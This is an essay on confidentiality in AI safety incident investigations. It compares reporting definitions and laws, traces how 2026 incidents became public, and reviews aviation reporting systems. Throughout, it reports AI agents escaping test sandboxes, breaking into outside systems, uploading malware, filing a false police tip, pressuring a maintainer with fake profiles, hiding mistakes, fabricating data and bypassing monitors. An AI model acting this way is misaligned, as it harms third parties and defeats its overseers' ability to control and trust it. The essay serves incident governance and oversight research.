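# Confidentiality of investigations into AI safety incidents under public and competitive pressure

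## What a confidential investigation withholds, from whom and for how long

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its operator has set. An investigation tries to establish what the system did, why the safeguards failed and who knew about the weakness beforehand. It is confidential if its organisers keep evidence, deliberations or findings from outsiders, whether temporarily or permanently. Aviation and medicine have long used confidential investigations. The theory is that people talk more freely when their words won't be published or used in a lawsuit, and that investigators make fewer mistakes when they can check a conclusion before announcing it.

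AI developers have had to consider in a hurry how confidential their investigations should be. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that during 2026 several AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) got out of their test environments, and that developers often disclosed these events only weeks or months later. Whether an inquiry can stay confidential under pressure from victims, journalists, staff, courts, regulators and competitors depends first on what its organisers promised to withhold, and these promises vary widely.

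### Incidents and near misses

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that they disagree on whether harm must have happened. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counts events in which an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The European Union's AI Act uses a narrower term, "serious incident", which also requires that harm has occurred. The AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced public collection, also includes near harm.

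A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. This wording follows *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the current US administration's name for advanced AI. The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator imposed, whether or not anyone outside is harmed. If an attacker tricked the agent, for instance by planting hostile instructions in a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed and look elsewhere for the primary cause. They also distinguish a control incident, which originates in the AI system, from an ordinary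 cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target. In its wide sense, "AI safety incident" covers both the harm that the OECD counts and the breaches of operator limits that the agencies count.

These definitions determine whether a developer has to tell anyone about an incident. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), requires reports of "critical safety incidents". Sidhu and colleagues list these as theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Only the deception clause covers events that have hurt nobody, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. New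 York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California officials said the event did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. A developer can therefore have an incident that is serious under one definition but that it has no duty to report under another. Near misses are even more private. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI, so most of what a developer learns from a close call stays within the company.

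### Who investigates, and what for

The developer is almost always the first to investigate, since it holds the logs. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes the usual response team as the developer's own technical, legal and security staff, joined in worse cases by outside lawyers, forensic consultants or government agencies. A developer can also bring in an outside evaluator, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. An industry body could in principle run an inquiry for its members, but the Forum's arrangement is so far more limited. Under an agreement signed in March 2025, members exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and may use what they learn only for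 listed safety and security purposes.

Governments can investigate through a regulator, an accident board or a legislative committee, but none of these is dependable yet for AI. GovAI describes the investigations that followed some of the 2026 incidents as limited and voluntary, and points out that the EU's reporting regime does not require an independent external investigation.

An inquiry may aim to learn from a failure so that it does not recur. It may aim to discipline, by deciding whether a person or firm broke the rules of a profession or licence and what sanction should follow. Or it may assign liability, by deciding who must pay or who is guilty. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting systems in nine American safety-critical industries, from nuclear power to pesticides. It groups discipline and liability under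 "accountability" and observes that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals call for opposite designs. If potential reporters expect a fine, a voluntary channel that leads straight to a regulator will produce few lessons. Wei and Heim suggest that pursuing both goals may require separate systems.

What must be kept confidential also depends on the investigation's purpose. An inquiry meant for learning can usually do without names. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites ICAO Annex 13, the international civil aviation rules under which states investigate near misses on a no-blame principle. A disciplinary body needs names, but it can withhold them until it has enough evidence to accuse someone openly. In a liability case, the defendant and the claimant both have to see the evidence in order to contest it,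 so secrecy between them is hard to defend.

This is hard to manage because the same set of documents usually serves every purpose. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a candid report may lay out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, and that a plaintiff or prosecutor could want those same facts. If an engineer writes "we knew in March that the filter leaked", that helps the next team and quite possibly also helps a lawyer bringing a case against the company.

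### What, from whom, until when

Any confidentiality rule can be described by what it withholds, from whom, and until when. People who say that an investigation "is confidential" have often settled only one of these, and two people who agree that it should be confidential may have entirely different arrangements in mind.

A confidential investigation can withhold five kinds of information: the fact that an incident happened; the identity of those involved, such as the company, the model, the engineer on duty and the victim; the raw evidence; the investigators' deliberations, including interview notes, drafts and discarded theories; and the findings. For an AI agent, the raw evidence is bulky and sensitive. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the American guidance, under which developers should preserve model weights, intermediate checkpoints, network logs,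 reasoning traces and even actions that the system tried but its controls blocked. Some of this evidence is a trade secret, some may contain users' private data, and some amounts to instructions for repeating the break-in. A rule can disclose some of the five kinds and withhold others, as many sensible rules do. Investigations in other fields commonly publish their findings but keep interviews confidential.

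Loose promises of confidentiality tend to fail because they overlook who can still obtain the information. A promise binds only the people who made it and anyone the law requires to respect it. Legal 500's *The Cyber Crossfire* (2026), a law-firm article on data breaches, warns that the US Congress generally does not accept that common-law privileges or privacy laws limit its power to obtain information, and that its committees often will not wait for a company's own inquiry to finish. A Senate committee may therefore be able to obtain a document that is protected from competitors. By contrast, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents that involve AI agents, proposes setting the level of detail by audience, with different levels for a public release, for researchers who need to reproduce a failure, and for a court.

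Confidentiality can end on a set date, after a particular event, or never. The event might be the repair of a security hole, a formal charge, or the publication of a final report. Sometimes the timing is left to judgement. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies advise sharing details with the public where appropriate and as early as feasible. A developer could follow that advice and disclose after a week or after a year. Without a definite end point, outsiders can't tell whether information is being withheld temporarily or permanently.

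### Six things that people mistake for confidentiality

Anonymity protects the source of a report more than confidentiality does, because even the recipient does not learn who sent it. For example, an engineer is anonymous when filing a warning through a web form that records no sender. In a confidential system, the recipient may know the sender's name but promises not to pass it on. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator, as collecting confidential reports.

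De-identification means removing whatever would reveal the person or company concerned and circulating the rest, as when an industry body sends its members an account of an agent's escape with the developer, model and date taken out. European aviation law (Regulation 376/2014) makes this compulsory and pairs it with a "just culture", meaning broadly that staff are not punished for honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out that a rare combination of details can still identify the person or company after the name is removed. This looks like a bigger problem for AI than for aviation, because thousands of flights resemble one another, whereas the Frontier Model Forum piloted its exchange among six companies. An engineer at any one of them could probably guess which of the other five had the unusual failure.

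Privilege is a legal rule that lets its holder refuse to give material to a court or an opposing party. A company relies on it when its lawyers commission the root-cause report and the company then refuses to give that report to the people suing it. The American guidance does not mention privilege, but National Law Review advises companies to have counsel direct investigations, where appropriate, so that they can claim it.

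A safe harbour is a promise that reporting an event will bring no penalty or a lighter one, and does not in itself keep anything confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) attaches the usual conditions, which are that the entity finds the violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. Certain serious or bad-faith cases are excluded. A regulator that halves the fine for any developer reporting within ten days has created a safe harbour, even if it publishes every report in full. The US government's AI task force discussed something similar in November 2026. It urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for twelve months so that AI companies would report them, according to an unnamed official in a Bloomberg story relayed by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. CNA, working from a government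 statement about the same meeting, mentions legal relief only for operators of critical infrastructure, so it is unclear whom the promise would cover.

Staged release means publishing in fixed steps, such as a notice within days, preliminary facts within a month and the cause once investigators have established it. This suits accident investigations because the facts emerge gradually. The EU's AI Act gives companies between two and fifteen days to notify authorities, depending on the harm, and the Frontier Model Forum complains that deadlines which assume a finished root-cause analysis produce unreliable reports. Setting a short deadline for the first notice and a longer one for the cause would address much of that complaint.

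Concealment is withholding information from someone who has a right to know it, as when a developer discovers that its agent has been inside a hospital's server and tells neither the hospital nor the authority it is legally required to notify. An opinion article in Independent Australia calls for rules that treat responsible reporting differently from concealment. This is reasonable but hard to apply, because the two look alike to outsiders for a while. A fair test is whether anyone without a stake in the silence knows that something is being withheld and when the withholding ends.

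### An invented case

Suppose a developer is testing an agent by having it look for security flaws in a practice network. Someone has misconfigured the network filter, and the agent gets through it to the open internet. It logs in to a small accounting firm's server with a default password, lists some files and leaves. The developer's monitoring team notices three days later.

Under the American guidance this is a control incident, since nobody told the agent to go there and it crossed a limit its operator had set. If the test had ended just after the agent found the gap, this would have been a near miss. It is probably not reportable under SB 53, because nobody died or was injured, no catastrophe occurred, and the agent did not deceive its developer. It is doubtful that the EU's "serious harm to property" covers viewing some file names. Other laws on computer intrusion may still apply. What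 happens next therefore depends largely on what the developer chooses to do and what it has already agreed to.

The developer shuts down the agent and similar ones, saves the logs and calls the accounting firm. The guidance recommends giving an affected party's responders timelines and transcripts, which the firm needs to change its passwords and check what the agent saw. The firm doesn't need the engineers' names or the records of other tests. The developer then reports the unsanctioned actions to the government and explains what it believes caused them. Meanwhile, the developer's investigators promise the engineer who set up the filter that her account won't be shared outside the inquiry, and then interview her.

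| Who | What they receive | What stays closed to them, and until when |
|---|---|---|
| The accounting firm | Within a day: times, accounts used, a transcript of the agent's actions on its server | Other test records and the interviews, for good; the cause, until the final report |
| The regulator | Within a week: the event, the developer's name, a provisional explanation; later the full findings | The interviews, for good |
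| Rival developers | After the repair: a de-identified warning about that type of filter | The developer's name, until the final report; the victim's name and the raw logs, for good |
| The public | The final report, with the victim's name removed | Everything else, for good |

For several weeks, the accounting firm knows that its server was entered and whose agent did it, the regulator knows this and the suspected reason, and a competitor knows nothing. All three positions are consistent with a single rule. The arrangement is fragile because the firm has not promised anyone confidentiality and could call a reporter at any time.

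### When confidentiality has survived

Confidentiality survives when people keep using the process and the protected material stays protected until the rule itself provides for its release.

An incident can become public without breaching the confidentiality of the investigation. If the accounting firm calls the reporter and the break-in is on the front page by Friday, the inquiry is still confidential, because the rule never bound the victim and the engineer's interview has not been released. If a court then orders the developer to produce the interview, confidentiality has failed, unless the promise to the engineer made an exception for courts. In that case, the promise covered less than she may have understood. The developer can also break the rule itself, without a leak or a subpoena, by announcing a cause before it has been fully checked to quiet the headlines.

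The other half of the definition covers a failure that is much harder to observe than a leak. Even if every file stays sealed, engineers who saw what happened to a colleague may stop volunteering sensitive information. If a reporting channel receives nothing for six months, the developer may have had few incidents, or its staff may no longer trust the channel. To tell which, someone would have to compare the reports with incidents that came to light another way.

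## How the AI incidents of 2026 became public

An investigator can keep an incident confidential only while nobody else has the same facts and is free to publish them. In 2026 this condition often failed, usually because AI agents had left their test environments and ended up on other people's computers. The owners had their own logs or learned from the developer what had happened, and they had no obligation to keep quiet. The table gives the dates of the main cases, all in 2026. A dash marks a missing date.

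| What happened | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Publication | What ended confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July, Hugging Face; 21 July, OpenAI | The victim |
| Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July, Anthropic | A rival's disclosure |
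| Agents running on an Anthropic model attacked real targets in a British government test | — | — | — | 4 August, UK AI Security Institute | A government |
| Google's systems committed breaches in a test | May | — | — | September, Wall Street Journal; then Google | The press |
| An OpenAI agent took non-public files from an Australian Medicare portal | June | — | 10 September | By 24 September | Probably a government |
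| An Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications | May and August | — | — | October, Anthropic | The developer's choice |
| An Anthropic model sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October, police statement | The victim, with the developer about to publish |

### Victims with something to publish

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face noticed within days and disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by an autonomous agent system whose underlying model the company could not identify. By then Hugging Face had brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement, but it was still working out whether the attack had reached any customer data.

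Hugging Face managed this without help from the developer. It had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack and used AI models to reconstruct the timeline in hours, which it said would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands, so it ran an openly downloadable model on its own machines. Few victims could do the same. The accounting firm in the invented case would probably have known nothing until the developer called.

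OpenAI, meanwhile, did not know that its own agents were the attackers. According to its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert led its staff to agents running the cybersecurity test, but at first nobody connected this with the news from Hugging Face. On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and said that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

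At that point OpenAI could choose the timing and wording of its disclosure, but it probably could not keep the incident secret. Hugging Face had a server name that led to OpenAI, and law enforcement already had a report of the break-in. OpenAI might have disclosed the incident anyway. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that a day earlier the company had described a separate incident, in which a pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

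The law did not clearly require disclosure of the break-in. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that the break-in arguably fell outside the definition of a critical safety incident shared by California, New York and Illinois. They consider a materially higher risk of catastrophe the hardest part of the definition to meet. Even if the laws had applied, they would have required little more than a date and a brief summary.

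OpenAI's post of 21 July left out many details. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more information, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put off journalists' questions the day before because the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report after its review but gave no date.

Hugging Face then published a 23-page post-mortem with contributions from OpenAI, as another Fortune (2026) article describes. OpenAI (2026) updated its own post on 28 July and disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. It published its full report on 26 August, the same day that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research released a separate one. For about four weeks before that, the fullest written account in public was probably the one from Hugging Face, the victim of the incident.

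Some facts became public only when OpenAI chose to release them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also dated 26 August, acknowledges that an internal team had seen warning signs in late May. Agents were exchanging messages through an improvised board and reaching the internet when they should not have. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what these signs meant. The technical report adds that on 27 June an alert had led responders to the same cybersecurity test, and that on-call staff had advised that there was no need to stop it.

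Hugging Face couldn't have found any of this in its logs. A victim's records can show what happened and sometimes which company was behind it, but not who inside that company had a warning and when. Investigators depend on the company's staff for that information. In this case, OpenAI kept control of it for five weeks after its first post. OpenAI has also withheld the name of one affected service, which appears in the technical report only as "Organization 1".

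An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and a spam filter caught it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* gives the dates from a police statement. The tip was dated 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, told the department on 7 October and met police officials the next day. On 9 October the police issued their statement, in which they also criticised the delay.

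Anthropic had told the police that it planned to publish a report, so they may have made the news public only slightly earlier than it would have been. Still, the case shows that a developer that warns a victim also gives the victim information it can publish, and a police department is accountable to its own public.

### A rival's disclosure sends a developer to its own logs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to reread its own test records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it started the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's post, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during a hacking exercise. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July.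 The two organisations it had reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to contact the third.

As far as anyone knows, no victim was about to expose these events, but outsiders held pieces of the evidence for weeks or months without anyone connecting them to an AI test. In one incident, a Claude model uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public registry, and 15 real machines ran it in the hour or so before the registry's automatic defences took it down. One of those machines belonged to a security company, whose scanner installs new packages to check them for malware.

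OpenAI's post gave Anthropic's staff something specific to search for. They checked 141,006 test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed, and found six in which the model had then broken into real systems. Anthropic then urged other developers to do similar reviews. Meta made its own disclosure on 5 August. The timing suggests that each company's announcement prompted the next, though for Meta the timing is the only evidence.

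Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, knew that the machines had live internet access. Calling the months from April to July a period of confidentiality would be misleading, because a company can't decide to withhold something it has not noticed.

In a letter of 10 August, Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen unusual activity, such as unexpected network traffic, before 23 July. His office complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic's reply had not addressed the question. If anyone had seen such traffic, part of the delay would look less like ignorance and more like a failure to act on a warning, as happened at OpenAI in May.

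Anthropic withheld some details when it published. It did not name any of the three organisations, and to protect them it at first promised only one transcript, a lightly redacted one about the malicious package.

### Governments, reporters and researchers

On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, revealed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had attacked real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. In the worst case, according to the August letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it. Because AISI knew about the incident, Anthropic could not have kept it confidential on its own unless their agreement let Anthropic veto publication.

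An OpenAI agent got past the access controls on a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public aggregate figures but no patient records, according to the *AI Security Incident Tracker* kept by the security vendor PointGuard AI. PointGuard says 84 days passed before notification. The government heard of the incident on 10 September, which would put the incident itself at about 18 June. PointGuard lists the case under 24 September and notes that the government is considering its legal options.

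Once a government knows about an incident, the developer no longer decides alone when the public finds out. But publication may still come late, because a government preparing a legal case has reasons to hold its evidence back, just as a company does.

Google's case is the clearest example of the press ending confidentiality. The breaches occurred during a test in May, and Google confirmed them in September after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Google may have been unaware of the breaches for part of those four months and kept quiet about them for the rest, but the two dates alone don't show how long each period lasted.

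Researchers outside the company, like reporters, can make an incident public. Global Security Mag's *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem*, a German trade commentary, describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents set up a lasting, unauthorised communication channel. OpenAI first classed it as misalignment (models acting against human intentions) rather than as a security incident. According to the commentary, this is why the incident became known only when researchers published their findings. Security teams have long-established practices for notifying outsiders, but those practices seem not to have been applied here because of OpenAI's internal classification.

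### How free is a free choice?

OpenAI has since changed its practice. Mother Jones reports that on 16 September the company announced it would also investigate and report misalignment, and that it described six cases in which models had covered up mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet without permission. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, including two belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. OpenAI did not regard any of these actions as a breach.

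Anthropic's October disclosure about visa forms also appears to have been voluntary. The model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form but submitted the real one instead. Hoefer writes that Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government, that none of the 20 incomplete applications went any further, and that the State Department said its systems had not been compromised.

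In most of these cases, someone outside the developer already had part of the evidence. The State Department had received the applications, and website operators commonly log their visitors. A developer in that position may reasonably expect the story to come out, so its decision to publish is only partly voluntary. OpenAI's disclosure of some of the cases from 16 September was more voluntary. It could very likely have kept them secret permanently, because a model that hides a mistake or invents a figure during internal work leaves no trace on anyone else's server.

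Arnold and Llerena point out that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. OpenAI and Anthropic account for nearly every row of the table. They may have had more incidents than other developers, or they may have looked harder and disclosed more.

### Fifty-nine public incidents and a much larger private number

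Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operator did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger held 59 incidents on 30 October. They date from July 2025 to September 2026 and range from escapes out of test environments to attacks through software that other people install. The median time from an agent's first action until a company disclosed the incident was 70 days.

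Manifold also checked whether companies had disclosed core details of each agent's setup, such as the model and version, standing instructions and reasoning settings. Companies had left 92% of these details partly or wholly undisclosed. They fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of these public incidents and the exact model and version in 12%.

Manifold counts its figure of 70 days from the agent's first action, so it includes the time before anyone at the company noticed as well as the time the company knew and said nothing. The Philadelphia tip took 83 days to become public, and Anthropic says it was unaware of the tip for 72 of them. Anthropic's April incident took at least three months to become public, with about a week of that coming after the review began. OpenAI went public two days after the alert of 19 July.

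In these three cases the developers kept quiet for only days once they understood that the incident was serious. The warning signs at OpenAI in late May are a counterexample, because somebody inside the company had seen them about three months before the public learned of them, even if the leaders responsible had not understood their importance.

The ledger also understates the median delay because it includes an incident only after someone has made it public, so recent incidents appear only if they were disclosed quickly. If an agent misbehaved on 1 September and its developer disclosed this 70 days later, on 10 November, the incident would miss a count that closed on 30 October. The ledger therefore omits incidents from the summer and autumn of 2026 that were disclosed slowly, as well as every incident that will never be made public.

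Manifold also has a commercial interest, because it sells AI security and benefits from worries about rogue agents. This doesn't invalidate its count, but another organisation should repeat it before anyone treats 70 days as established. A single median is also a poor guide to any one case. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days is long, but that the right interval depends on the kind of incident and how long the weakness takes to fix.

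METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from an organisation that is not a vendor, can't settle the matter because METR scores something else, namely how far an agent knowingly went beyond its task and what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Twenty-five of the listed incidents involve both. No agent in these incidents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the logs, and METR infers that routine monitoring could catch all of them if developers applied it. This fits what happened at Anthropic, where the evidence from April was already in the company's own records before anybody had a reason to look for it.

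In September, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. According to Mother Jones, Axios's sources said that most of the results were not public and that the events were not known to have caused tangible harm. If the total were only 20,000, Manifold's 59 would be about 0.3% of it.

That percentage is not a disclosure rate, because Manifold counts harmful actions at any company, while the Axios figure covers two companies and includes behaviour that they deliberately allow in safety tests. The Axios figure also rests on unnamed sources, and a single faulty test can produce several records of much the same event, as when four of Anthropic's six runs hit the same organisation. Still, a gap this wide is hard to explain by definitions alone. It suggests that confidentiality holds fairly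 well when an event stays inside the developer's own systems and no victim, foreign government or rival has evidence of it, although someone did tell Axios that the reviews existed.

The table can't show how often confidentiality survives, because it can't include incidents that stayed secret or that the developer never detected. The last column also involves some judgement. For instance, Anthropic looked because of OpenAI, but nobody forced it to publish what it found.

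Another weakness is that most of the dates come from the developers. The Hugging Face case is the best documented, because Hugging Face published its own account before it knew OpenAI was involved. In the Philadelphia case, the police can check when the tip arrived and when Anthropic called, but they have only Anthropic's word for when it first found the incident.

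## Whether confidentiality makes people report more frankly

Investigators depend on the developer's staff to learn who had noticed a fault before an incident, or why nobody acted on it. The main argument for confidentiality is that staff will say more if their statements stay confidential.

The argument for confidentiality has four premises: people withhold information when they expect blame; a promise of confidentiality makes them expect less blame; franker reports are more informative than guarded ones; and the lessons reach someone who can use them. If any of these is false, a developer can keep an inquiry secret and gain little from it. Most of the evidence comes from aviation, and it shows much more about whether people report than about what anyone learns from the reports.

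### Why people keep quiet

Hudson's *Drawing the Line*, a paper on safety reporting in civil aviation, notes that besides fearing punishment, people may stay silent because they worry about looking unprofessional or have news that those in authority don't want to hear. Confidentiality helps with embarrassment if colleagues never learn the reporter's name, but it does little to make unwelcome news easier to report when the report goes to the managers who don't want to hear it.

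People also have to realise that there is something to report. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by a director of the Danish aviation authority, puts recognising an event before the motive to report it. Someone who has recognised an event then weighs the value of reporting it against the possible consequences. They also have to know the reporting system and find it easy to use.

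In the AI incidents of 2026, failure to recognise problems seems to have mattered at least as much as fear of reporting them. Anthropic says it did not know that its test machines were online, and OpenAI says its leaders did not understand the warning signs from May. If these accounts are right, a promise of secrecy would not have revealed either problem sooner. But both accounts come from the companies themselves, and it is more comfortable for a company to say that it missed a problem than that its staff were afraid to report it.

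### How NASA takes the name off a report

In December 1974 an airliner crashed on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. Christensen says the crash led to the first American reporting system. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, says the investigation revealed how little parties in aviation were telling one another. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. By August it had arranged for NASA to receive the reports, because it expected people to disclose more to an agency that could not punish them.

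The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a form, on paper or online. An identification strip on the form carries the reporter's details.
2. NASA screens the report. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator. In both cases the names stay on.
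3. For every other report, NASA can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. It then stamps the strip with the time, returns it and keeps no copy.
4. NASA deletes whatever else could identify the reporter or anyone named in the report. According to NASA (2021), this covers companies as well as people.
5. NASA passes urgent hazards to the FAA once the names are out, and publishes regular findings for the aviation community and the public.

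A report is therefore confidential while NASA knows who sent it, and anonymous once NASA no longer does. This protects reporters better than a promise to keep their names secret, because anyone who demands the file after that point will find no name in it. The FAA says that NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality. The FAA sponsors the programme, so it is not a neutral judge, but the protection built into the design does not depend on its claim.

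Protection from punishment is a separate part of the bargain. The FAA does not use ASRS reports for enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents, but it may learn of the same violation from another source and take action. It can then still find that the pilot broke a rule. It will impose no fine or licence suspension, however, if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
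- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) returns a strip to the person reporting as proof that they filed a report. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using the system after he flew into restricted airspace near a busy airport. Another transmission had blocked the words that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear", and he took an instruction to stay out as permission to enter. ASRS handles this kind of error best, because it did no damage, could easily happen to someone else, and might have stayed unknown if the pilot had not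 reported it.

AOPA says that pilots often file to get the waiver, which makes ASRS weaker evidence for confidentiality than its reputation suggests. Pilots get secrecy and leniency together, so it is unclear from the number of reports how many they would file if NASA offered only secrecy. Gilbert (2007), in *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system*, reports that some pilots had tried to file for themselves and their first officer together, and that NASA told them only the person named on the strip was eligible for the waiver.

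### Denmark before and after 2001

Denmark's experience is closer to an experiment, because its secrecy rules changed twice. In 1997 a freedom of information request forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of occurrence reports. Airlines and other operators complained, and the accident investigators stopped giving the authority supplementary information. Christensen says that in 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996.

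SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article in an aviation safety encyclopaedia, says that in 2000 Denmark's air traffic service provider, regulator and professional organisations were worried that staff were not reporting when aircraft came too close together. Staff feared sanctions, particularly if they were partly at fault. The next year, Parliament changed the law to require staff to report, with a fine for failing to do so. Anyone who reported within 72 hours was safe from prosecution and discipline, unless the case involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The law also exempted the reports from freedom of information requests and made it an offence to breach their confidentiality.

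Confidentiality has limits even inside the system. At Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, investigators may give management a reporter's name if they find gross negligence, substance abuse or a loss of competence. The employer may then retrain the controller or take them off duty for safety reasons, but not as punishment. Controllers could reasonably find that distinction less reassuring than lawmakers intended.

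The Danish government's conference paper *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives results from the system's first two years. Flight reports rose by more than 75%. In 2002 the aviation authority received 3,617 reports in total, including about 870 on air traffic control, where many events had previously gone unreported. Reporting stayed near that level. Christensen counted 20,722 reports by March 2007, or about 3,700 a year.

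These figures can't show that confidentiality caused the rise, because reporting became compulsory at the same time. The authority also issued new forms and told each profession which events to report. The immunity rule gave even people who distrusted the system good reason to report, because if a pilot reported a controller's mistake, the controller was safe only if he had reported it too.

The rise also started from a low base. If flight reports had followed the general fall and were still at their 1998 level when the law changed, a 75% increase would have brought them to only about 88% of the 1996 figure. Part of the apparent success may therefore have been recovery from the damage of 1997.

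The fall after 1997 is better evidence than the rise after 2001, because Christensen mentions no change in penalties or in the duty to report when secrecy ended. It is still one comparison between two years, from an authority that had wanted the law changed. But it suggests that people who have been reporting in confidence will stop when they see their reports released. A developer runs the same risk if interviews from an AI inquiry leak.

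Neither count measures frankness, because a hundred bland reports raise the total more than one full confession does. A stronger test would compare how many independently recorded radar events staff reported, and how fully, before and after the change. An AI developer could similarly check staff reports against the alerts in its own monitoring logs.

### Whether anyone learns

Franker reports are useful only if someone acts on them. The Danish authority noticed many reports of aircraft or vehicles nearly straying onto runways and ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Further analysis showed that the problem was mainly leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Christensen reports 23 runway incursions in Danish private aviation in 2002, 52 in 2003, 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006.

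This looks like learning, and some of it probably was. The doubling in 2003 is more likely to reflect increased noticing and reporting by pilots than a sudden decline in how well they flew. Some of the later fall could likewise mean that pilots lost interest in reporting once the campaign was over.

The hospital evidence is less encouraging. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could properly compare. For AI, they recommend compulsory reporting of defined incidents, voluntary reporting of others, and a channel for the public and journalists, because each misses things that another can catch.

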